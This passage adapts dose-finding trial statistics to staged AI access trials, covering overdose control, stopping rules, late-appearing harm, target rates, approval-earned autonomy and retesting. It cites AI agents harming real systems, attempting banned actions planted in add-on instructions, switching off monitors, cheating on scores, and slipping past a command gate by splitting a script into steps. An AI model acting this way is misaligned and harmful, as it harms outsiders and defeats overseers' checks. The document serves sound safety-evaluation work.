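With the usual limit of 25%, the example looks like this after the 20 harmless runs at level 2:

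| Level | Estimated harm rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% | Open to the next cohort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 3% | Yes |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3% | Yes |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3% | Yes |
| 4 | 5.4% | 42% | No |
| 5 | 11.4% | 42% | No |

The trial still moves to level 3, but now because of the risk at level 4 as well as the order of the ladder.

The limit also expresses how much worse overshooting is than undershooting. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, explains that a limit of $\alpha$ treats an overdose as $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as bad as an underdose of the same size. The ratio is 3 at a limit of 25% and 19 at 5%. An access team loses little by undershooting, so it has good reason to choose a limit well below 25%.

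Overdose control limits the probability of an overshoot but not its size, which is a weakness on a ladder with few levels. If the next 20 runs, at level 3, are also harmless, the probability that level 4 exceeds the target falls to 20%, so level 4 opens. But the probability for level 5 is also 20%, so the rule would open level 5 too, even though its estimated harm rate is 7.2%. Owners can avoid this by requiring both a low probability of overshooting and an estimated harm rate at or below the target.

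The probability also depends on the working model. A team that distrusts the curve could use only the runs at the level in question and treat all harm rates as equally likely beforehand. It would need 27 harmless runs to bring the probability that the harm rate exceeds 5% below 25%, or 52 runs if one of them ended in harm. This calculation can't justify the first cohort at a new level, which has no runs yet, but it is a useful check before the owners recommend a level at the end.

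### Coherence

A trial can stay within its overshoot limit and still raise access immediately after a harm event, which its owners would find hard to defend. In 2005, Cheung introduced a principle against this, called *coherence*. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) explains that a coherent design never raises the dose straight after a patient has a toxic reaction and never lowers it straight after a patient has none.

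When patients enter in groups, the dose may not rise if the latest group's toxicity rate is at or above the target, and may not fall if the rate is at or below it. In an access trial with cohorts of 20 and a 5% target, one harm event in the latest cohort matches the target exactly, so the access level has to stay the same.

An interval design can break this rule because it pools all the runs at a level. Suppose a BOIN trial moves back and forth between levels 3 and 4:

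| Cohort of 20 | Level | Harm events | Total at that level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 of 20 | Raise |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 of 20 | Lower |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 of 40 | Raise |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 of 40 | Lower |
| Fifth | 3 | 2 | 2 of 60 | Raise |

The last decision raises access after a cohort with a 10% harm rate. This doesn't contradict Liu and Yuan's proof, which concerns the total at the current level. Owners who want coherence between cohorts can add an override that turns such a raise into a hold. Cheung describes overrides as the most straightforward approach for complex designs. The alternatives are to use a design already proved coherent or to check every possible sequence of outcomes before the trial. Cheung also notes that coherence is an ethical principle and may not give the most efficient estimates.

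Overdose control is coherent as long as the limit stays fixed, but in practice the limit often changes. With a 25% limit and no strong prior expectations, the second patient gets a dose a quarter of the way up the range. In Babb and colleagues' example, a trial of the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil, the dose rises from 140 to 211 mg/m² after one good result. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, note that clinicians may find such a jump too large, and that some trials have started with a low limit and raised it towards 50% as evidence accumulated. But raising the limit can cause the dose to rise straight after a toxicity. In a trial that Wheeler simulated with the 5-fluorouracil settings, an increase from 25% to 29% after the fortieth patient would have been enough to do this. Real trials have raised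 the limit in steps of four or five percentage points.

The solution in the 2017 paper is to relax the limit only in response to harmless outcomes. An access team could likewise relax it only after a cohort with no harm events.

*Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a cancer trial that used an overdose limit and barred raising the drug doses after any dose-limiting toxicity in the latest cohort. The second rule would be strict in an access trial with cohorts of 20, because even at a true harm rate of 1%, 18% of cohorts would contain a harm event and block an increase in access.

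### Stopping rules

Sometimes even the lowest level is too harmful. Brock gives an example in which the trial stops if there is at least a 70% probability that the lowest dose has a toxicity rate above 35%. After one toxicity in three patients, this probability is 35% and the trial continues. After four toxicities in six patients, it is 87% and the trial stops without recommending any dose.

For the access ladder, suppose the owners stop if they are more than 80% sure that level 1 exceeds the 5% target, again treating all rates as equally likely beforehand. If the first cohort of 20 runs has one harm event, the probability that level 1 exceeds the target is 72% and the trial continues, but with two events it is 92% and the trial stops. This rule would stop the trial after the first cohort 26% of the time if level 1's true rate were exactly 5%, and therefore tolerable, and less than 2% of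 the time if the true rate were 1%.

Simulations of cancer trials show the same trade-off. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) tested eight designs with and without a full set of stopping rules. When the lowest dose was the right one, one design chose it in 87% of trials without the safety rules, but with them it stopped half of its trials because that dose was classed as unsafe. When every dose was unsafe, another design stopped for safety in only 29% of trials and recommended the lowest dose in half of all trials. Owners therefore need to simulate their stopping rules together with the rest of the design.

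A working model can also lead investigators to reject a level that nobody has tried. In another of Brock's examples, three patients start at the second dose and all three have toxicities. The model then gives an 87% probability that the lowest dose has a toxicity rate above 35%, which is enough to end the trial. Under a "rescue" rule, the investigators must treat two patients at the lowest dose before stopping, and the trial continues if both tolerate it. Such a rule is even more useful for AI, where harm at a higher access level may be poor evidence about harm at a lower one.

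The order of the rules can matter too. One of Brock's trials has a maximum of 18 patients and a minimum of six at the recommended dose. After 18 patients, only three have received that dose. The trial continues if the minimum takes priority and stops if the maximum does, so the protocol has to specify the order.

Trials also stop because they seem to have succeeded. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) warns that when several cohorts in a row stay at one level, investigators find it hard not to read this as convergence and may end the experiment too early.

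### The conflict between treatment and learning

A trial can settle on the wrong level and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Cheung gives an example with a 20% target, two patients at a time and no working model, so results at one dose barely affect the estimate for the next. The first two patients take the lowest dose and have no toxicities. The next two take the second dose, and one has a toxicity. The estimated rate there is now 50%, so the trial returns to the lowest dose. It stays there however well later patients do, because no one takes the second dose again and its estimate can't improve. If the second dose was exactly on target, the chance of getting stuck this way is at least 36%.

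Larger cohorts reduce this problem but don't remove it. With cohorts of 20 runs and a 5% target, an access level whose true harm rate is exactly 5% has about an 8% chance of producing three or more harm events in its first cohort. Under the same kind of design, that result would permanently keep the trial below that level.

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design can be certain to settle permanently on the right dose for every possible toxicity curve, even with unlimited patients. A trial that always treats the next patient at its current best estimate of the right dose therefore can't be relied on to find that dose eventually.

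The proof compares two situations with the same harm rate at the dose where the trial has settled. On the access ladder, suppose level 3 has a harm rate of 3% in both situations, while level 4 has a rate of 20% in the first and 4% in the second, so the right answer is level 3 in the first and level 4 in the second. The first 20 runs at level 4 will include two or more harm events 93% of the time in the first situation and 19% of the time in the second. A design that responds to such results by settling on level 3 will usually be right in the first situation. In the second it will be wrong, and more runs at level 3 will never reveal the mistake because the harm rate there is the same in both situations.

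The theorem assumes a finite set of doses, a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends only on the dose, and a toxicity rate that rises with every step and lies strictly between 0 and 1. It places no other restriction on the curve, so a design may still settle on the right dose if the true curve belongs to a narrower class. The continual reassessment method relies on its one-parameter curve being close enough to the truth. Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, proved that an interval design settles on the right dose if that dose is the only one whose rate falls within the chosen interval. In their randomly generated examples, this condition held far more often than the condition that one-parameter models need.

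The other option, which Azriel and colleagues recommend, is to keep using both of the doses whose estimated rates lie on either side of the target. One version alternates between them. Another usually gives the dose that currently looks best, but uses the other one with probability $1/k$ on the $k$th occasion that the same pair comes up. Over the first hundred occasions, it uses the other dose about five times on average. The trial never stops testing that dose, though its share of patients shrinks towards zero.

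In their simulations, the advantage of the continual reassessment method over equal alternation depended on how steep the curve was. With a steep curve, a 30% target and 50 patients, alternation found the right dose about as often (63% against 65%) but treated fewer patients at that dose (37% against 51%). With a shallow curve and a 20% target, alternation found the right dose more often (34% against 27%) and treated slightly more patients at that dose.

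Some statisticians reject this kind of experimentation on ethical grounds. O'Quigley and Conaway hold that the patients in a trial must themselves receive what appears to be the best dose. An AI run isn't a patient, so this objection has less force in an access trial, and extra runs at the lower of the two levels have little downside. But the upper level's estimated harm rate is above the target, so overdose control will often rule it out. If the harm stays inside the test environment, the owners could set aside a fixed number of runs at the upper level to check that estimate. If the harm could reach outsiders, they should not use the upper level and should accept that they may have stopped one step too low.

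### Harm discovered after the next decision

The methods so far assume that evaluators know the outcome of every run before they choose the next level, but some harm takes longer to appear. For example, an agent might leave a stolen password in a file that another program reads a week later. Anthropic found the three cases described earlier only when it reviewed past runs.

Late harm is a familiar problem in cancer trials, which often count only the side effects of the first treatment cycle. Barnett and colleagues cite a review of 445 patients in which 57% of severe toxicities came after that cycle. Following every patient to the end before making each decision is possible but slow. In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) calculated that waiting for complete follow-up would have lengthened a pancreatic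 cancer trial from 75 weeks to 162.

That trial used the time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, which Cheung and Chappell introduced in 2000. The investigators fix an observation window of length $T$. A patient who has gone time $t$ without a toxicity gets a weight of $t/T$, and a patient who has had one gets a weight of 1. In an access trial, write $w_i$ for the weight of run $i$ and $R_{k_i}$ for the harm rate at its level, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run has ended in harm and 0 if it hasn't. The probability of the results is then proportional to

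$$\prod_i (w_i R_{k_i})^{y_i}\,(1 - w_i R_{k_i})^{1-y_i}.$$

A run followed for half the window without harm contributes $1-R/2$. Two such runs contribute $(1-R/2)^2$, which is nearly $1-R$ when $R$ is small, so each counts as about half a clean run.

Applying this to the 20 harmless runs at level 2 gives different answers depending on how long the evaluators have followed them:

| Follow-up of all 20 runs | Estimate at level 3 | Probability that level 3 exceeds 5% | Probability that level 4 exceeds 5% |
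|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the window | 6.6% | 20% | 58% |
| Half the window | 4.6% | 11% | 51% |
| The full window | 2.7% | 3% | 42% |

After a quarter of the window, level 3 meets the 25% overdose limit, but its estimated harm rate is still above the target, so a team that requires both conditions would wait. By halfway through the window, level 3 meets both.

Harm events always count in full, so early ones have a large effect. If one of the 20 runs has ended in harm by the halfway point, the estimate for level 2 is 10.2%. If all 20 had finished the window with only that one harm event, the estimate would be 6.3%. This difference is reasonable if harm is equally likely at any time in the window, because one event by halfway suggests that another may follow.

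That assumption often goes unchecked. Yin and colleagues reviewed 61 trials that used this method, and 54% of them gave equal weight to every part of the window. Most did not report when the toxicities occurred, so readers could not tell whether the weights were reasonable. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial with unequal weights over a 52-week window, in which a patient without a toxicity counts for 60% after 8 weeks and 80% after 12.

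*Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) suggests comparing the decision if every pending patient has a toxicity with the decision if none does. If the two decisions match, there is no need to wait for the pending results. For example, under the BOIN boundaries for a 5% target, access can be raised after 39 completed harmless runs with one pending, because one harm event in 40 runs still permits a raise. With two runs pending, the decisions differ, because two harm events would mean a hold.

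### Why the window is hard to set for AI agents

Doctors choose the window from experience with the treatment and the disease. In Yin and colleagues' review, it ranged from 3 to 104 weeks, with a median of 12. Radiotherapists know roughly when lung damage tends to appear, but harm from an AI agent has no comparable biological timetable. A malicious package does damage when someone installs it, and a leaked password does damage when someone uses it. Either could happen the same afternoon or a year later.

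The evaluators also have to find the harm. If they check the logs only once a month, a run that finished 29 days ago has almost full weight under the usual formula, even though nobody has looked at it. A better formula would increase a run's weight when someone reads its transcript, reviews its network logs or searches for anything it left behind, rather than as days pass.

The speed of AI testing creates another problem. Patients join a trial over months, so some have long follow-up by the time the next decision is due, but an AI team can make hundreds of runs in a day. With a 30-day window, 600 harmless runs followed for one day would count about as much as 20 followed to the end. Yet a harm that takes two weeks to appear could go undetected in all 600.

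Hospital trials guard against late harm with minimum follow-up rules. In CHARIOT, an oesophageal cancer trial, investigators follow the first three patients for the full 24-week window before any dose increase. The pancreatic cancer trial required two patients to complete nine weeks at a dose before anyone received a higher one, but Yin and colleagues found that the fifth patient received a higher dose when only one patient had completed the nine weeks. An access trial needs a similar rule that requires a stated number of runs to be followed for the whole window before each increase in access, no matter how many other runs have been partly followed.

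The team must also decide how to count incomplete runs. In a lung cancer trial that van Werkhoven and colleagues describe, patients counted for less if they received less than 80% of the planned drug and had no toxicity, but any toxicity still counted in full. A run in which the agent crashes before using its new tools should likewise count for less than a full clean run.

Even a very long window can't correct for harm that the checks never find. If they catch only half of all harm events, a level with a true harm rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 5%.

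## Statistical theory: choosing the target harm rate and dividing it

The designs described so far take the target harm rate as given. Cancer trials usually set it between about 20% and 33%, so up to a third of patients may have a serious side effect at the recommended dose. Oncologists accept this partly because their patients have a disease that may kill them and often have no better treatment. Doctors have also traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better, so a dose that harmed nobody would probably be too weak. Hospital staff can treat most of the side effects, and the patients who take the risk have agreed to it and may benefit.

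None of this applies to outsiders such as the software maintainer, who never agreed to take part and gains nothing from the trial. A 25% target for that kind of harm would copy oncology's number without the consent and possible benefit that justify it there. The 5% target in the worked examples has no special justification either.

Outsiders can also be at risk in two senses. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, and separates individual risk (one person's chance of dying in a year) from societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many). A trial with live internet access could pose a tiny risk to any one outsider and still be quite likely to harm someone.

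### Numbers proposed for frontier AI

Some industries publish limits for harm to the public, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

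AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows only that harm is possible, while the likelihood of harm depends on much else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it.

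The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a developer that did set numerical limits. The developer's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are rates per question, much like a target harm rate per run, and in both cases the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. If answers were independent, a user who tried 20 restricted questions on a model at the 1-in-20 limit would get at least one answer 64% of the time.

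Other proposals start from the harm to society. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests expressing risk tolerance as the probability of a specific scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, sort systems by the likelihood and severity of harm. In their illustration, fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and serious harm might be acceptable at a 1% chance but not at 5%.

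Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose calculating expected harm for each way an attacker might use a model. For attack route $j$,

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, add up the routes, and scale the total by how widely the developer releases the model. For a sense of what counts as catastrophic, they point to laws in California and New York that use thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The method is more useful to an access trial than its numbers, since Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative.

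An annual limit can imply a very small rate per run. If people used a model a million times a year in ways that could damage infrastructure, a 10% annual limit would allow about one success in ten million uses. No trial could check a rate that low by counting successes. Evaluators could instead break the attack into steps and test each one from the point where the earlier steps have already worked. Four steps that each succeed one time in ten give an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, and evaluators can measure each step in a reasonable number of runs.

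Expected harm isn't useful for the very worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero then makes expected harm infinite, so the sum can't distinguish a safer access level from a more dangerous one. Owners have to leave such outcomes out of the sum and address them with barriers and bans.

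A target can also drift if its owners define it relative to a baseline. Many developers measure marginal risk, the difference from a baseline such as their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in absolute risk. If each new model's harm rate were allowed to be a fifth higher than the last, a 5% rate could reach 12.4% after five models.

No outside body sets any of these numbers for frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts this with cars and aircraft software, where engineering standards specify how much assurance is enough for a given risk. Participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The owners of an access trial have a conflict of interest, because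 a higher target lets them finish sooner but exposes outsiders to more harm.

### The price of a target in clean runs

A lower target costs more runs. Suppose evaluators want to be 95% confident that a level's harm rate is below $\epsilon$, and every run so far has been harmless. If the true rate were $\epsilon$, then $N$ independent runs would all be harmless with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. The evaluators need enough runs to push this below $\delta = 5\%$, which gives

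$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A handy approximation is the *rule of three*: divide 3 by the target.

| Target harm rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

These are minimum figures, because correlated runs carry less information.

This standard is much stricter than the one the earlier designs use for raising access. At a 5% target, BOIN raises access after 20 harmless runs, even though those runs can't exclude a true harm rate of 13.9%. The standards differ because a decision to raise access commits the owners to only one more cohort and can be reversed, whereas a final recommendation may govern thousands of later runs.

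Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good levels. A level with a true harm rate of 1%, a fifth of the target, would get through 59 runs without harm only 55% of the time. Owners can improve those odds by planning a longer test that allows a few harm events:

| Harm events allowed | Runs needed at a 5% target | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
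| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

Teams have to choose the row before the test starts. A team that plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 if it sees one harm event gets two chances to pass. At a true harm rate of 5%, it would pass about 7.5% of the time.

### Earning autonomy through approvals

The same formula can govern an agent already in use. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply it to a gate made by their own company, Pheo. Before an agent runs a command, the gate assigns the command to one of 33 classes, such as writing documentation or reading a password file. At first a person has to approve these actions. Each approval adds one to a count for that class on a given resource, such as a code repository, and a rejection resets the count to zero. Once the count reaches a threshold, the agent can take that kind of action on that resource without asking.

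A common threshold is ten clean approvals, which Taneja and Weber argue is far too low. After ten clean trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is still 25.9%, so ten trials can barely distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. That bound is not the chance that the next action fails, which would be about 8.3% if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand.

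They propose choosing the threshold from the operator's own tolerance for each class:

| Tolerated failure rate | Proposed classes | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Documentation, tests, reading files | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Business logic, dependencies, merges | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None (shown to price a stricter tolerance) | 598 | 3,807 |

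Pheo has not yet adopted this. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the product still uses a threshold of ten for every class that can earn autonomy.

The numbers in the last column are so large because one rejection resets the count of consecutive approvals to zero. In the test, an agent installed 53 software add-ons, and the gate held an ordinary shell command for approval about 2.7 times per add-on. At that pace, the agent would need about 143 installations before such commands could run without review. But the column is calculated for an agent whose true failure rate equals the tolerated rate. An agent that failed 1% of the time would need about 81 reviews to get 59 approvals in a row, so a good agent would need far fewer reviews than the table suggests.

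A less obvious flaw is that nothing limits the number of resets, so any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce a long enough streak. An agent that failed 10% of the time, twice the tolerated rate, would get 59 approvals in a row after about 5,000 reviews on average. The 95% confidence applies to one block of 59 chosen in advance, not to the best streak in an unlimited history. Limiting the number of resets would fix this.

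The agent can never earn autonomy in 13 of the 33 action classes, however good the record. These include running code straight from the internet, reading credentials, destructive commands, deploying software and changing who has access to a system. Taneja and Weber reason that a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. Such bans affect ordinary work. The agent attempted a banned action in 23 of the 53 installations where the add-on's own instructions included one, and the gate stopped all 23.

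A ban also depends on the gate recognising the banned action. The gate checks one command at a time, and it missed all three test cases in which one command saved a script and a later one ran it. An action that should never earn autonomy could therefore pass as a series of ordinary shell commands, which can earn it.

The most serious limitation is that the ledger records only what happened under review, and promotion then removes the reviewer. Clean approvals therefore reflect the reviewer as well as the agent. If the reviewer approved everything, any agent would be promoted after 59 actions. If the reviewer missed half of the bad actions, an agent that failed 10% of the time would look like one that failed 5% of the time. Taneja and Weber know of no way to solve this from the ledger alone. A sandboxed access trial offers a way, because evaluators can let the agent act without approval and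 judge the results afterwards.

### Dividing the target

A single target for all harm would count a deleted test file the same as a stolen password. Aviation regulators, by contrast, divided a total limit among individual types of failure. At the time, serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. This suggested a total limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* translates this last limit as one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

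The figure of a hundred was arbitrary, but the method starts from a total that the public might accept and keeps that total fixed when engineers discover another way the system could fail. If an access team gave each new harm type its own 5%, the total would grow with every type added. The team should also reserve part of the total for harms that nobody has listed.

#### By severity

Aviation also permits lower failure rates when the consequences are worse. The compilation *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the permitted ranges. Minor failures can happen between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 flight hours, major ones between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million, and hazardous ones between once in 10 million and once in a billion. Catastrophic failures must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

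An access team could do something similar by giving each kind of harm a weight and setting its target in inverse proportion:

| Harm event | Weight | Target | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes unrelated records in a staging system | 1 | 5% | 59 |
| Switches off the monitor | 10 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Copies private data to a decoy address | 100 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| Reaches a real outsider | – | None | No number is enough |

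The weights and targets are illustrative. The three numerical rows each contribute 0.05 to a weighted total of 0.15. Separate limits prevent one kind of harm from using up another's share, which a limit on the total alone would allow. For example, a level where 1% of runs deleted records and 0.14% copied private data would have the same total of 0.15, although its rate for the worst contained harm would be almost three times the target.

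#### By type of harm

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) sets a separate risk bound for each of six domains: cyber, chemical and biological, violence, fraud, disinformation, and harassment. A developer may release a system only if its measured risk is within the bound in every domain, so good results on harassment can't compensate for bad ones on cyberattacks.

If the six bounds add up to 5%, the total harm rate can't exceed 5%, even if some runs cause more than one type of harm. Dividing the 5% equally gives each domain about 0.83%, and showing that a domain's rate is below that takes 358 clean runs. Each of those runs must also give the model a real opportunity to cause that type of harm. Eslamimehr's experiment gave each model 36 directly unsafe requests across the six domains, an average of six per domain, and six clean answers can't exclude a failure rate of 39%.

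Requiring a pass in every domain doesn't make a wrong release more likely, because a system whose true risk is too high in one domain passes that domain's test at most 5% of the time. However, safe systems fail more often. A system with a 90% chance of passing each domain's test would pass all six only 53% of the time if the results were independent.

Eslamimehr also allows for differences between the test and real use by assuming the worst for a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases that might be unlike anything in the test. For a harm rate, this means counting all those cases as harmful, so a measured 2% with a 5% allowance becomes $0.95 \times 2\% + 5\% = 6.9\%$, which is over a 5% target. Most of that figure comes from the allowance, so owners would need some evidence for it.

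#### By access level

A harm event usually has worse consequences at higher access levels, which is a reason to lower the target $\theta_k$ as the level $k$ rises. The highest tolerable level is then the highest $k$ for which every level up to and including $k$ meets its own target.

Suppose the targets for levels 1 to 4 are 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.5%, with no outside harm permitted at level 5. On the example ladder, where the true rates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the right answer is then level 2. A uniform 5% target would give level 3.

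The earlier designs can work with separate targets, but they need larger cohorts at the higher levels. With a 2% target, the BOIN boundaries fall to about 1.57% and 2.38%. One harm event then keeps access at the current level only if that level has had 43 to 63 runs, and lowers access if it has had fewer. At a 5% target, the range for a hold was 17 to 25 runs.

Anterola and colleagues make a similar adjustment for release conditions. In their model, public access through an interface has an exposure of 1, more restricted access has less, and openly downloadable weights can have more. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise want more cautious triggers for open weights, because a developer can't recall them after release. On the access ladder, write access to a system with a backup could have a higher target than write access to one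 without.

### A rate per run and a budget for the trial

A trial can stay within its target rate and still do a lot of harm, because the rate doesn't limit the number of runs. If $n_k$ is the number of runs at level $k$, the expected number of harm events in the whole trial is

$$B = \sum_k n_k R_k.$$

Suppose one team makes 20 runs each at levels 1, 2 and 4 of the example ladder and 100 at level 3. It should expect $0.2 + 0.4 + 2 + 5 = 7.6$ harm events. A second team makes 200 runs at each of the first three levels, so it never exceeds the 5% target. It should still expect 16 harm events, about twice as many as the first team, which made 20 runs at double the target rate.

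*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar calculation by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considers how likely a medical device in a clinical trial is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed.

Owners can make $B$ a limit. If they allow ten harm events in total and six have occurred, four remain. If the harm rate at a level might be as high as 20%, a cohort of 20 runs could be expected to use all four, so the owners might allow only five runs. A limit on total events also restrains a team that can make hundreds of runs in a day, which a target rate alone does not.

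The distinction matters most for outsiders. Anthropic found three cases in its review of 141,000 runs. That is a rate of only about 0.002%, but each case affected real systems. To expect only a tenth of a case over the same number of runs, Anthropic would need a rate below 1 in 1.4 million.

A budget can cover a period of time as well as a trial. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would fail five times on average in 1,000 unsupervised actions, and would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. They advise an operator with a quarterly failure budget to work backwards from it. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions below 5%, the rate per action would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 58,404 clean test runs, or about 58 for every later action. If use doubles each quarter, the target rate must halve each quarter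 to keep the expected harm constant.

### Testing several levels

Each time evaluators test a level, they may wrongly conclude that it is within the target. Suppose all five levels have harm rates just above 5%, and each gets its own test with a 5% chance of a wrong pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly passing at least one level is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Taneja and Weber point out the same problem in their ledger, where every combination of class and resource has its own count. An operator with 100 combinations, each with a 5% chance of being promoted by mistake, should expect about five mistakes.

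The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the five tests, giving each 1%. For a 5% target harm rate, this raises the number of clean runs required at each level from 59 to 90.

When access rises one level at a time, the evaluators don't have to divide the 5% error among the tests. If they fix the order of the tests in advance, start at level 1, and stop at the first failure, each test can use the full 5%, and the chance of wrongly passing one or more levels is still at most 5%. To see why, take the lowest level whose true harm rate is too high. The trial can't wrongly pass a higher level without first wrongly passing this one, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This holds even if harm doesn't rise with access or the results at different levels aren't independent.

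Testing levels in a fixed order has the disadvantage that bad luck at a low level ends the trial. If all five levels had a true harm rate of 1% and each needed 59 runs without a harm event, the trial would pass all five only about 5% of the time. With 181 runs per level and up to four harm events allowed, it would do so 83% of the time. A fixed order saves runs because each level can use the full error rate, but owners should use some of the saved runs to lengthen the tests.

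BOIN and the continual reassessment method don't follow a fixed order, because they can return to a level several times. Owners can use either design to choose one level, and then test only that level on new runs. Because this is a single test, its chance of a wrong pass stays at 5%.

### Retesting after a patch

The fixed-order guarantee depends on the trial ending at the first failure. In practice, a developer whose model fails at level 3 will probably change the prompt or the monitor and try again. If the change did nothing and the true rate is just above 5%, each new test has another 5% chance of a wrong pass. The chance of at least one wrong pass reaches 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten. Retesting mostly helps systems whose true rate is barely above the target. At a true rate of 10%, ten attempts at a test requiring 59 clean runs would produce a pass only about 2% of the time.

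If a patch does have an effect, the system that passed levels 1 and 2 is no longer the one being tested. A new instruction that stops an agent from deleting records might make it more likely to cheat on its score. Eslamimehr's release certificate covers the model, prompt, tools and routing together, and a material change to any of them cancels it until the developer repeats the evaluation. The developer therefore can't use old results to justify releasing a changed system, but could still keep trying until a test happened to come out well, because the release formula has no term for the number of earlier failures.

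Owners can allow for retests by giving each version a smaller share of the 5%. The first version might get 2.5%, the next 1.25%, halving each time. The total stays below 5% however many versions follow. With a 5% target harm rate, the successive versions need 72, 86, 99 and 113 clean runs per level, so each patch adds only about 14 runs per level. Starting again from level 1 adds many more runs than the stricter standard does.

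The retest also needs new tasks. Developers usually write a patch after studying the failed runs, and the patched agent may behave well on the tasks from those runs but still fail on similar ones. The old tasks can show whether the repair worked, but only runs on tasks the developers haven't seen should count towards the 72.

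## Statistical theory: correlated outcomes and shared deployments

The numbers of clean runs in the previous section are valid only if the runs are independent. Fifty-nine runs are weaker evidence if they all repeat one task or if one agent can read another's notes. Taneja and Weber treat their thresholds as minimums because an agent's repeated actions on one resource are correlated.

Runs can end alike for three reasons, which need different remedies:

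| Kind of dependence | Example | Assumption it breaks | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Twenty runs attempt the same task | Every run adds as much evidence as the last | Use more tasks and testers |
| Interference | One run leaves a password that another uses | A run's risk depends only on its own access level | Isolate runs, or count the whole deployment as one unit |
| Common cause | One web page sets off the same flaw in every run | Harm events come a few at a time | Stagger runs and cap how many happen at once |

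### Clustered runs

Some tasks are more likely than others to lead a model to do harm, and some testers are better at provoking it. Runs that share a task, a tester or a prompt form a cluster, and their outcomes tend to match.

The *beta-binomial model* gives each cluster its own harm rate and treats the runs inside it as independent once that rate is fixed. The rates vary between clusters according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the average rate $R$ and the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ as

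$$R = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

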